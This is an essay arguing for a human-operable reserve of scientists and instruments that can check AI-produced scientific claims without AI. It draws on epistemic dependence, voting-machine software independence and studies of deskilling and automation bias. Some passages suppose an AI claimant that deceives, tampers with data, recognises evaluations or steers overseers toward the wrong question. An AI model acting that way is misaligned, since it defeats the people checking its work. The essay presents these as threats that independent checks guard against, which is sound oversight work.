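# Keeping a human-operable base of science and measurement alongside superhuman AI

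## What a human-operable base is and why it has been proposed

A human-operable base is a reserve of people, instruments and experiments that a society keeps able to produce scientific results with no artificial intelligence (AI) at any step. The case for having one starts from situations like the following. Suppose an AI system reports that an industrial solvent found in drinking water is harmless below a certain concentration. The system designed the study, controlled the robots that dosed the cell cultures, used its own software to turn the detector signals into toxicity scores, did the statistics and wrote the report. A health agency now has to set a legal limit. Its toxicologists can read the report and see nothing wrong with it, but none of them can grow the cells or run the detector by hand, or interpret the raw signals without the software. All the evidence they could use to check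 the claim comes from the AI system that made it.

Research has moved some way towards this. In a test in July 2026, an AI system called Biomni planned a whole gene-editing experiment and left only the bench work to people, according to 张 (2026), in *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, found that nearly half of the 600-odd scientists it surveyed use some form of AI every day. Respondents also described a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. But Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, judges that the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal".

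### What the base would be for

Such a reserve could serve three purposes, and one built for a single purpose may serve the others badly.

To check claims in the solvent case, the agency needs a few toxicologists who can dose a culture themselves, instruments whose readings the claimant cannot alter, and enough time to test the one finding the regulation depends on. The toxicologists need to do only a little science, but they need to do it without help.

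Carrying on if AI is withdrawn requires a different kind of base. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains itself. People who relied on it would have their vaccine, but nobody could say why the vaccine works "or carry on if the oracle were withdrawn". An outage, a war or a government order to shut down a misbehaving system might similarly cut off access to AI. A reserve for such cases needs people with a broad range of skills, including testing water, calibrating scales and releasing batches of medicine, though they would probably work more slowly and less precisely than before. Their skills would not need to extend to the newest claims.

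The remaining purpose, preserving human understanding, may not require a laboratory free of AI. Heidari, a computer scientist, and Mohseni, a philosopher, both at Carnegie Mellon University, accept that people can gain real understanding through AI-assisted learning. Carter (2026), in *The Legibility Problem*, an essay on AI findings that people cannot follow, proposes a "translation layer" between machine science and human science. Such software might teach people a great deal, but it would do little for the health agency, which doubts the software itself.

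All three purposes need people who still have the skill, and skill fades with disuse.

### Epistemic dependence

Scientists ordinarily take results on someone else's word, so it takes an argument to show that taking them from an AI is a problem. Philosophers call this reliance epistemic dependence, and Hardwig (1985) analyzed it in *Epistemic Dependence*. Suppose person A has evidence for a proposition and person B has none, but B has good reason to think that A has done the inquiry that yields such evidence. Hardwig held that B then has good reason to believe the proposition, even if B could never follow A's evidence, and that people who insist on working everything out for themselves end up with cruder and less rational beliefs.

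B's reason is unusual, though, because it is evidence about A and does not strengthen the case for the proposition itself. Hardwig concluded from this that B may rely on C, who relies on A, but the chain is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence.

Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example was a 1983 physics paper on charmed particles with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups then went through 2.5 million photographs, measured 300,000 events, processed the measurements by computer and were left with 47 usable events. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the article was produced. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might call for. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence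 for it, or the knower in such cases is the community.

He also noticed that biased or lying experts are less of a problem for their peers than for laypeople, who have few ways to discover the bias or the lie. Among peers, "they will be found out". The base is an attempt to give an AI something like peers, people who can examine the evidence for its claims themselves. They could do this only for the claims within their reach, which may be a small share.

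### Whether dependence on AI is different

The prevailing view among philosophers of scientific collaboration is that a scientist may rely on an instrument without understanding it, as long as someone trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it. Trust in this sense applies only to agents who can take responsibility and could betray that trust. Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that nobody can fill this role for an opaque AI system, because nobody can follow all the computations of a large neural network.

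Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, replies that AI poses no new problem here. The counterexample is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Ortmann argues that scientists are right to rely on it despite its opaque workings, because reliance requires only established reliability. Establishing it takes compelling empirical evidence that the system is reliable in the context at hand, and trustworthy researchers who did the testing properly. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, made a similar point in a discussion that the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings described on their blog in 2026. His example was that crystallographers may hit on the conditions that make a protein crystallise without fully knowing why they work. That is true, but crystallographers can at least see whether a crystal has formed.

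Ortmann's argument removes the need for anyone to understand how an AI system reaches its answers, but one can accept all of it and still want a base for checking claims. Researchers could test AlphaFold2 because other people had measured protein structures in laboratories. The program's own confidence scores would have been a poor substitute. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI, 2026) reported a study in which every protein-structure tool tested rated its own accuracy higher than the results warranted. Makhatadze, the scientist who ran the study, recommended verification by physics-based methods. A good record in familiar territory is not enough either. As *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) points out, errors are most likely to go unnoticed where background knowledge is weakest, which is where science works. If AI systems came to make the measurements as well as the predictions,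 the trustworthy researchers in Ortmann's conditions would have nothing to test them with unless somebody had kept a way of measuring without those systems.

Heidari and Mohseni defend a version of that need. They argue that depending on a human expert is acceptable because the understanding still exists in a person whom others can question, contest and hold to account. When no one understands an AI's output, the community has no such person. Reliability may be enough for knowledge, but in their account science also aims at understanding.

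An obvious objection is that science loses understanding all the time. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments depend on, and few researchers could compute by hand what their statistics package computes. Heidari and Mohseni answer that such understanding usually moved to other people, such as toolmakers, specialists and teachers. They add that earlier tools took over single steps and left people to judge the outcome, whereas AI can perform the whole cycle, including the criticism through which people would otherwise catch its errors. For the base, the important loss is criticism, because a field can manage without knowing how its software inverts a matrix as long as somebody would notice a wrong answer.

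### Capability retention and the outside check

This reply rests on the principle that one indispensable aim of science is durable, collective human understanding of the world, in the service of human ends and values. Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into three dimensions. Comprehension is the ability to explain a claim, including its assumptions, methods and limits. Critical assessment is the ability to challenge a claim and reject it if necessary. Capability retention is the community's ability to keep exercising the necessary skills without becoming wholly dependent on a particular AI system. They expect that comprehension will often survive heavy use of AI, but that over-reliance will most readily erode the other two.

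Capability retention comes closest to a human-operable base, but it is a looser requirement because it refers only to "a particular AI system". A community that could switch from one company's model to another's would satisfy the literal wording, whereas a human-operable base has to work without any AI model.

Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons for the principle. The first is that understanding is valuable in itself. The second is that it is useful, because people who understand how something works, including the AI they depend on, can foresee where it will fail, find out what went wrong and fix it. The third is that a society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and they cannot do this with things they are unable to contest.

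The need for an outside check on AI is part of the usefulness rationale for a human-operable base. Proponents grant that AI does the central work of science better than people do, with fewer errors, less bias and less effort, so that their case will still hold as the systems improve. They do not grant that AI shares human aims. Greater accuracy today does not guarantee accuracy in a new domain or show that a system pursues human ends. Confirming either requires a check that does not rest wholly on the systems in question, and until someone has confirmed it independently, that check needs people who understand the science. Proponents concede that if alignment (getting AI to pursue the ends people intend) were verifiably solved, this rationale would carry less weight, while the other two would be unaffected. Checking might therefore be a temporary reason to keep a base.

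Heidari and Mohseni's practical recommendations are less strict than this argument. They let AI independently replicate experiments with new data and do much of the validation of results. They would have young researchers do the work unaided until they are competent, which supplies people who could run an outside check. But if an AI replicates an AI's finding and no human repeats any of it, the health agency would learn only that two AI systems agree. Heidari and Mohseni also admit that money spent explaining results that already work cannot be spent finding new ones.

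### What makes a check independent

Having people do the checking is not enough, because a technician can carefully measure a water sample by hand after an AI-run storeroom has handed over the wrong bottle. A more exact test, called software independence, comes from the literature on voting machines. Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and Wack, a specialist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposed it in a draft paper (2006), and Rivest developed it in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (2008).

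Software independence was proposed in response to touch-screen voting machines that store votes only in their own memory. The software may well be correct, but nobody can convince the losing side that it is, and a recount would only read the same memory again. A voting system is software independent if no unnoticed fault or alteration in its software can change the result of an election without leaving some way to detect the change. Rivest suggests testing a system by imagining an adversary who can secretly replace any of its software. If the adversary could then rig the election without fear of detection, the system is software dependent.

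An optical scanner that reads paper ballots is software-independent, although it relies on software, because officials can count the paper by hand. Errors may still go undetected, since some voters never look at the ballot a machine prints for them and audits usually count only a sample. Rivest requires only a sufficiently high probability of detection when people are reasonably alert. He also distinguishes weak software independence, which only makes it possible to detect that something went wrong, from a strong form that lets officials correct the outcome without holding the election again.

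An AI-independent check adapts this idea to science. It is a check whose result an AI's error or deception cannot change without someone noticing. Rivest and Wack wrote about elections, and the extension to science is not theirs. Applied to the solvent, the thought experiment gives the claimant secret control over every program and data file within its reach. The claimant would still have great difficulty getting a false claim through the check without leaving a trace if the toxicologists drew and sealed their own water samples, dosed their own cultures and counted the surviving cells under a light microscope. If they also kept the samples, they could work out the right answer after an alarm, which corresponds to Rivest's strong form.

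Rivest's maxim, "Verify the election results, not the voting system", carries over as advice to check the claim and leave the model alone. So do his reasons for rejecting the usual alternatives:

- Test runs on election day fail against malicious code that can tell a test from a real vote. An AI that recognises an evaluation raises the same difficulty.
- Confirming that a machine runs the certified version of its software does not show that the certified version is free of errors.
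- Running several machines from different vendors in parallel helps only if their faults are independent, which Rivest thought hard to secure in practice.

There is some evidence that the faults of different AI models would not be independent. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 leading models from four providers hypothesis-writing tasks in two natural sciences, and the models' answers converged in meaning. The experiment did not measure how often models miss the same mistake, but it gives reason to be cautious about treating agreement among models as independent confirmation.

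The analogy with voting is weak in places. A voter who fills in a paper ballot sees it before any machine reads it, but a scientific record often originates inside the instrument. Rivest's example of an electronic poll book is closer to the laboratory case. If only software records how many people voted, counting the ballots by hand cannot show whether the number of ballots is right. Similarly, recounting the cells proves little if the claimant chose which water samples entered the study. Rivest's definition also does not cover a screen that shows one candidate's name slightly brighter, because no correct outcome exists until the voter has chosen. An AI that steered the agency towards the wrong question would likewise pass every test of independence.

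### Where to draw the line

"No AI at any step" still leaves open how much computing the base may use.

The strictest version has no computers. It leaves the claimant almost nothing to tamper with, and people would keep every skill themselves. It is also the only version that would keep working if computing failed. But Hardwig's physicists already needed computers to find their 47 events in 1983, so a base without computers could not do the particle physics of four decades ago, or most analysis of large data sets. People could still weigh, titrate, culture and count, which covers more of public health than one might expect.

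Allowing conventional software, which follows rules written by people, restores most of what the base would otherwise lose. It admits ordinary statistics, simulations and proof assistants, which are programs that check each step of a formal proof. But Rivest's concern about voting software also applies here. He thought it effectively impossible to show that a complex program contains no error that could change the result. A laboratory could adapt his remedy for voting by keeping a record outside the program and checking a sample of the results against it by hand. AI systems now also write code, so a laboratory that updates its statistics package may bring AI-written code into the base without anyone having decided to. To avoid this, it would have to freeze old versions and maintain them itself.

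Including older and weaker AI would extend the base's reach further, to protein-structure prediction and the automatic reading of images. A frozen model has a track record, the claimant cannot alter a copy on a disconnected machine, and that copy would still run if a supplier cut off its service. But the older model may share the claimant's faults. Bisht and colleagues cite work in which a model picked up another model's tendency from number sequences the other had generated, though no single output showed any sign of it. A claimant that learned from an older model's output could have inherited its blind spots, and the older model might then miss the resulting errors. People also stop practising whatever the older model does for them.

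Strictly, the definition of the base excludes older AI. An AI-independent check can still use older AI on the same terms as the optical scanner. For example, an old image classifier may count ten thousand cell cultures, as long as people can recount a random few hundred that the classifier did not choose.

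## How experts lose skill when AI does the work

The people in a human-operable base would have learned their skills by doing scientific work themselves. If AI takes over most of that work, they will practise less and may lose those skills. Researchers call this loss deskilling. The health agency in the solvent example could employ the same toxicologists for ten years and then find, when it needed a check, that none of them could still dose a cell culture reliably. Deskilling is separate from the problem of trainees who never acquire a skill because AI did the work while they were learning.

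### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic account of how experts lose skill to automation is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It discusses industrial plants in which a computer controls the process while a human operator stands by, and includes some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean circumstances that produce the opposite of what one would expect.

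Engineers who automate a plant may regard its operators as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate everything they can. The operators keep the tasks the engineers could not work out how to automate. Usually these are watching the automatic system and, when it fails, taking control or calling someone more experienced.

Taking manual control of an automated process requires skill. An experienced operator can move the process smoothly to a new level with very few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the feel for how large an adjustment to make and when, so an expert who has only watched the controls for years may have become a novice again. Once the output starts to swing, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was a mistake. The plant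 probably is faulty, since otherwise nobody would have taken over. Bainbridge therefore argued that a takeover calls for an operator with above-average skill, but that automation has by then made the available operator less skilled.

Diagnosing a fault takes knowledge, which also fades. People easily recall only what they use often, and they develop knowledge of how a plant behaves only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. Bainbridge thought that people would retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. She reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had built up by running the plants manually, which later generations would not have. Even fresh skills are not enough for a quick takeover. Operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process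 was doing, but a supervisor who has to react to a sudden alarm does not have that understanding.

Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

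Bainbridge considered another difficulty more serious. The company installed the computer because it controls the process better than the operators do, then asked the operators to check that it is working properly, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task." The computer weighs more variables, more quickly and by more exact criteria, than a person can follow as it happens, so operators can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable overall. If the company automated the process because human judgment was not good enough, that judgment is a poor basis for rejecting the computer's decisions.

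### From the control room to the laboratory

Scientists who use AI are moving towards the operator's position. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026), an article comparing human and machine problem-solving, cites evidence that people who use generative AI shift their effort from producing work to checking it. Suppose one of the agency's toxicologists now supervises an AI system that runs her assays, and reads summaries in which nearly every run has passed. She no longer handles the cultures, so she gets worse at spotting unhealthy cells. She once knew that a volatile solvent can evaporate from an open plate and make a poison look harmless, but she hasn't had to think about it for years. She also doesn't know that the laboratory changed its supplier of growth medium last week, as she would if she had been working at the bench.

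Bainbridge also warned that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so nobody sees the trend until the controller no longer can. Analysis software that corrects every plate for drift could similarly hide a culture that is slowly dying. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Where people must monitor a computer's decisions, she wanted it to work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if another method would be technically more efficient.

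Friedrichsen, in *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies the paper to people who supervise AI agents. He is a software engineer giving his opinion, without measurements. He thinks the loss of skill does not show yet because today's supervisors did the work themselves until recently, and that by the time it shows, it may be too late to counter it effectively. He suggests that a new job may emerge, the "AI fixer", who keeps doing by hand what AI usually does and whom companies call when their AI fails. The staff of a human-operable base would have much the same job, but would also have to look for failures that nobody has reported.

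The comparison with control rooms is limited because scientists often have more time. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not in a hurry, but struggle when they are. A toxicologist checking a claim may have weeks to reread a protocol and redo a botched dilution, so some loss of speed would hardly matter. It would matter more if AI suddenly became unavailable and a city needed its water tested that day.

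The scientist is worse off in another respect, because poor laboratory technique can produce a plausible number. When a toxicologist who is out of practice gets a result that contradicts the AI's claim, she has to wonder, as the operator does, whether the system or her own technique is at fault. The agency would probably suspect her technique, since the AI has the better record. A check by people out of practice could therefore be dismissed even when it gives the right answer.

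### How much skill people lose without practice

The standard estimate of skill loss through disuse predates modern AI and comes from *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), which pooled 189 data points from 53 articles. Less than a day after training, people had lost almost nothing. After more than a year without practice, the average loss was about 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after such a gap performs worse than about nine in ten people who have just finished training. People lost more skill on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks scored for accuracy than on those scored for speed.

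That estimate probably overstates the danger for an experienced scientist. Studies of this kind usually teach people a task and retest them after a gap, but a toxicologist with twenty years at the bench starts with far more practice. She would also still use some of what she knows when supervising assays.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested people closer to her position. They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning had mostly survived, although they seldom practised either. They had more trouble with the mental work of flying by hand, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. How well they had kept these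 mental skills seemed to depend on how actively they followed what the automation was doing. The sample was small, and there are no test results for these pilots from before they flew automated aircraft, so some of them may never have been good at these tasks.

Both studies suggest that losing judgment is a bigger worry for science than losing manual skill, the problem Bainbridge described. A toxicologist may still pipette well long after she has lost the habit of asking whether the dose range makes sense.

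Outside aviation, when accountants at one firm lost an automatic system they had used for more than a decade, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system did not involve AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes the 2018 study of the firm by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) analyses the firm again and argues that reliance made both the workers and the organisation complacent, so people paid less attention to what they were doing and to keeping up their competence. It adds that managers and workers alike could fail to notice the loss. This evidence comes from one firm, and the accountants' skills were not measured beforehand, so it shows that a whole office can lose routine skills without noticing, but not how often that happens.

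Lenharo cites a 2026 survey in which 77 percent of US physicians and 70 percent of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. But they cannot tell from a general worry which skills they have lost.

### What happened in colonoscopy

The most direct measurements of deskilling by AI come from colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes growths, called adenomas, that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later. AI software can now mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

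*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. For a separate trial, the centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practised for nearly 28 years on average. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower.

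Several things besides AI changed in those months. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity, and the centres performed almost twice as many of the relevant examinations in the second period as in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully at each patient. The study has no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether this happened. Patients in the second period were also somewhat younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, though the statistical adjustment should have corrected for much of this.

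The drop was also uneven in a way that chance might explain. Centres with high detection rates beforehand lost the most, as one would expect if some of those rates had been high by chance that autumn. The detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent for five female doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent for 14 male doctors, and the men's change was well within the range of chance. Budzyń and colleagues also raise the possibility of regression to the mean.

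In the second period, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the examinations they did with AI, which is also below the 28.4 percent before they had it. This makes the study harder to interpret. Perhaps the doctors had become worse and AI made up for only part of the loss. But a heavier workload or a change in patients would also lower the rates both with and without AI. After adjustment, the AI-assisted rate did not differ significantly from the rate before AI.

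Even if AI caused the whole drop, it probably did not do so through disuse in Bainbridge's sense. These doctors did nearly half of their examinations in the second period without AI, and three months is a short time to forget a skill practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI, and a mammography study in which doctors detected less when they expected computer support. That would be a change in attention, which may begin and end sooner than forgetting.

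Doctors debated the finding in letters to the journal. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) described the change as skill reallocation in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study. When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and give their attention to something else, such as exposing hidden stretches of the bowel. van de Sande and colleagues considered this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their own study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials.

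Two other studies did not find a decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 matched examinations without it. Doctors' detection rates in the rooms without AI did not decline, and the rates of doctors who were good at the start improved. Doctors may have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could mask a small loss of skill.

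The adenoma detection rate may also be a poor measure of how well doctors find dangerous lesions. A letter responding to Okumura and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed to a table in the study's supplement. Doctors working without AI had found significantly more large adenomas, and had found invasive cancers at more than double the rate of doctors working with it. The letter suggests that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The study did not allocate patients at random, so the patients examined without AI may have been sicker. If the letter's interpretation is right, though, the detection rate could hold steady while doctors got worse at finding dangerous lesions.

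The other study, from Norway, was *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it and then without it again. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and fell to 36.3 percent without it, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was practically the same as at the start.

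The Norwegian trial is better evidence than the Polish comparison in some ways, because it was prospective, followed each doctor through all three phases and covered more examinations. But it also lacked a control group that never used AI, and some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval on the change in odds after AI runs from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. With a starting rate of 28.3 percent, that interval includes a fall to about 23 percent and a rise to about 31 percent, so a loss almost as large as the Polish one could have gone undetected.

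Pedersen and colleagues think that timing may explain the conflicting results, because they tested doctors after AI had been withdrawn, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Doctors' attention might recover once they know that AI will no longer help them. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have paid AI little attention and never come to depend on it, since they found no more growths with it than without it. Neither explanation accounts for the Japanese doctors, who kept their skills although they also worked sometimes with AI and sometimes without it.

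*Augmentation or erosion?* counted the Polish study as the only direct evidence of how clinicians perform without AI after using it. The studies from Japan and Norway make deskilling by AI look less certain than that result suggested, but they concern one visual task that people kept practising. No comparable measurement exists for scientists who give up experimental design or data analysis for years, and the older research on disuse is a better guide to what would happen to them.

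### Anchoring on the AI's answer

Even a checker who has kept her skills may fail if she sees the AI's answer first. People tend to stay close to an answer they have seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Deferring to a machine's suggestion when it is wrong is usually called automation bias.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image, the radiologists saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had made some of these ratings wrong. When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20 percent of the time, those with moderate experience about 25 percent, and even the most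 experienced only about 46 percent. Every image came with a suggestion, so we can't tell from this study how the radiologists would have done on their own.

Training people to use AI critically may not be enough. In a later trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan short clinical cases to diagnose, with advice from a chatbot. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI. One group got sound advice, and the other got advice with deliberate errors in half the cases. The physicians who got faulty advice scored about 73 percent, and the others about 85 percent. The trial was small and used written cases instead of patients, but it involved ordinary conversational AI, and the physicians were free to ignore the advice.

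Anchoring is a bigger problem for the base than for a hospital. A hospital needs the best combined result, and if the AI is usually right, doctors who lean towards its answer will usually be right too. The base exists for the cases where the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI system makes 100 false claims and a checker working alone would catch 80 of them. If seeing the claims first makes her accept more than half, as the experienced radiologists did with the wrong suggestions, she would miss more than 50 instead of 20. Her check would not be AI-independent, even though the claimant had tampered with nothing, and the agency would believe it had independent confirmation of every false claim she accepted.

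So she has to make and record her own reading first. In the solvent case, a colleague could label the culture plates with codes so that the toxicologist counts surviving cells without knowing which dose each plate received or which dose the claimant called safe.

### Reading first, working unaided and practising on simulators

There is some direct evidence that it helps to give one's own answer before seeing the AI's. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to interpret X-rays with AI assistance. Some saw the AI's findings immediately, while others first had to record a provisional reading. Those who recorded a reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. This may be a mixed result for a hospital, because the radiologists also kept some of their own mistakes. It is mostly good for the human-operable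 base, because a checker's mistakes do less damage if they differ from those of whoever made the claim.

Similar designs have reduced people's reliance on bad advice outside medicine. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing, such as making users decide for themselves before they see the AI's recommendation. This reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did, but participants rated the most effective designs lowest. People in a hurry will probably skip a step they dislike, so the base would need to withhold the AI's answer until the checker has filed hers. Deciding first also takes extra work. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a control system performed worse with computer aid because the operators still made every decision themselves and had to check the computer as well.

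Recording her own reading before seeing the AI's keeps a person's judgment independent that day, but it preserves her skill only if she does it regularly and the reading takes serious work. Bainbridge's main proposal for preserving skill was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. The letter writers who responded to the Polish study recommended something similar for hospitals. Van de Sande and colleagues call it "AI-off practice" and want hospitals to measure doctors' performance with and without AI as two separate indicators.

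The evidence that regular unaided work preserves skill is mixed. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator and found that recent practice predicted how precisely they flew. That fits Bainbridge's advice, although the pilots in the 747 simulator had kept most of their hand skills with little practice. In colonoscopy, the Polish and Japanese centres both mixed examinations with and without AI, and only the Polish doctors seemed to get worse. If the Polish result is real, alternating in this way may not preserve skill. Mori told Lenharo that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now."

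Aviation has nevertheless made practice compulsory. Under US rules, airline pilots may fly passengers only if they have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, which can include simulator flights. A 2013 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule requires airlines to train pilots in simulators to fly departures and arrivals by hand, cope with unreliable airspeed readings and recover from stalls. The FAA also sent airlines a safety alert that year, after its analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors. The alert encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in normal service when conditions allow, but did not require this.

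These rules show that a regulator can make an industry practise skills that its machines have mostly taken over, but they are weaker evidence that the practice is enough. Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots, who would have had to meet a rule about recent landings, yet the pilots struggled with navigation and diagnosis. Three landings exercise a pilot's manual skill more than her reasoning. A rule for the base that required only three unaided assays every 90 days could have the same flaw if technicians followed a printed protocol each time. The toxicologist would also need to choose the doses and controls herself and decide what the result means.

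Simulators let operators practise on faults that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that operators could learn fast and accurate reactions only on a realistic one. Simple pictures of a control panel can train people to spot a fault only if it is visible after the readings have settled. If operators have to recognise the fault from how the readings change over time, the simulator has to reproduce those changes.

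Much of what a base needs would be cheap by those standards, because a checker seldom needs fast reactions. A drill might consist of sealed vials whose contents only the organiser knows, plus a set of records with a planted fault such as a mislabelled plate or a wrong dilution factor. Drills like these are also a better measure of skill than ordinary work, because the organiser can fill every set with difficult cases and knows exactly which ones a person missed. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop like the Polish one would require about 820 unaided examinations before and 820 after, more than all 19 Polish doctors together contributed to either period. A base with a dozen toxicologists could never monitor its own decline by counting how often their ordinary work turned out well.

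Bainbridge pointed out that drills cannot simulate unknown faults, and that practice in recognising known faults does not teach people to deal with new ones. She recommended teaching general strategies, for example by presenting trainees with unlikely events that only the trainer knows about in advance. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. An advanced AI system may well make errors of a kind no human scientist has made, and drills would prepare people least for those. The base's staff should also write their own drills, since a claimant that wrote them would know which faults the checkers had practised finding.

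### Practising work that AI does better

Bainbridge wrote that perhaps the final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because they so rarely need a person to step in. Operators of a plant with frequent alarms stay in practice without extra training. Scientists would also stay in practice if an AI system made many obvious mistakes, because they would constantly have to redo its work. As the mistakes become rarer, the people who maintain the human-operable base have to set aside many hours for practice, and their results fall further behind what the AI would have produced.

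In medicine, having experts work without AI to keep their skills can harm patients. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If that figure holds in daily practice, every 100 colonoscopies that doctors do without AI would leave about eight more patients with an undetected adenoma. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies in US veterans' hospitals in which AI improved detection whatever the doctor's skill. But in a German trial with experienced doctors, AI brought no significant improvement, according to ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (2026), although the trial might have missed a small one. The experienced doctors in Norway did not benefit either. The harm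 to patients could thus be close to zero or quite serious, and it will grow if the software improves.

A laboratory can usually practise without risk to anyone, for example by repeating an experiment that an AI system has already done. But the toxicologist knows that the repeat produces nothing new, and if the Polish doctors really did become less focused, she might also be less focused on work that nobody will use. Bainbridge gives some reason to think that people want to keep their skills. She knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She argued that skill is a large part of a worker's status and gives operators confidence that they can take over if they have to.

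Van de Sande and colleagues would object to practising everything. They think a profession should decide which tasks it can hand over, as clinicians have handed work to calculators, and protect only the abilities it needs when the machine fails. On this view, a human-operable base should maintain a short list of skills. The toxicologists, for instance, would need to be able to plan, run and interpret a test of one chemical, but not to screen thousands.

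Experts can get some of their practice by checking real AI claims. A toxicologist who tests an AI's claim from scratch uses the skills the base is meant to preserve, and the agency gets a result it can use. But the agency would choose claims for their importance rather than the practice they provide. If the important claims in a given year all concern drinking water, the people who know how to test air or food will need drills to stay in practice.

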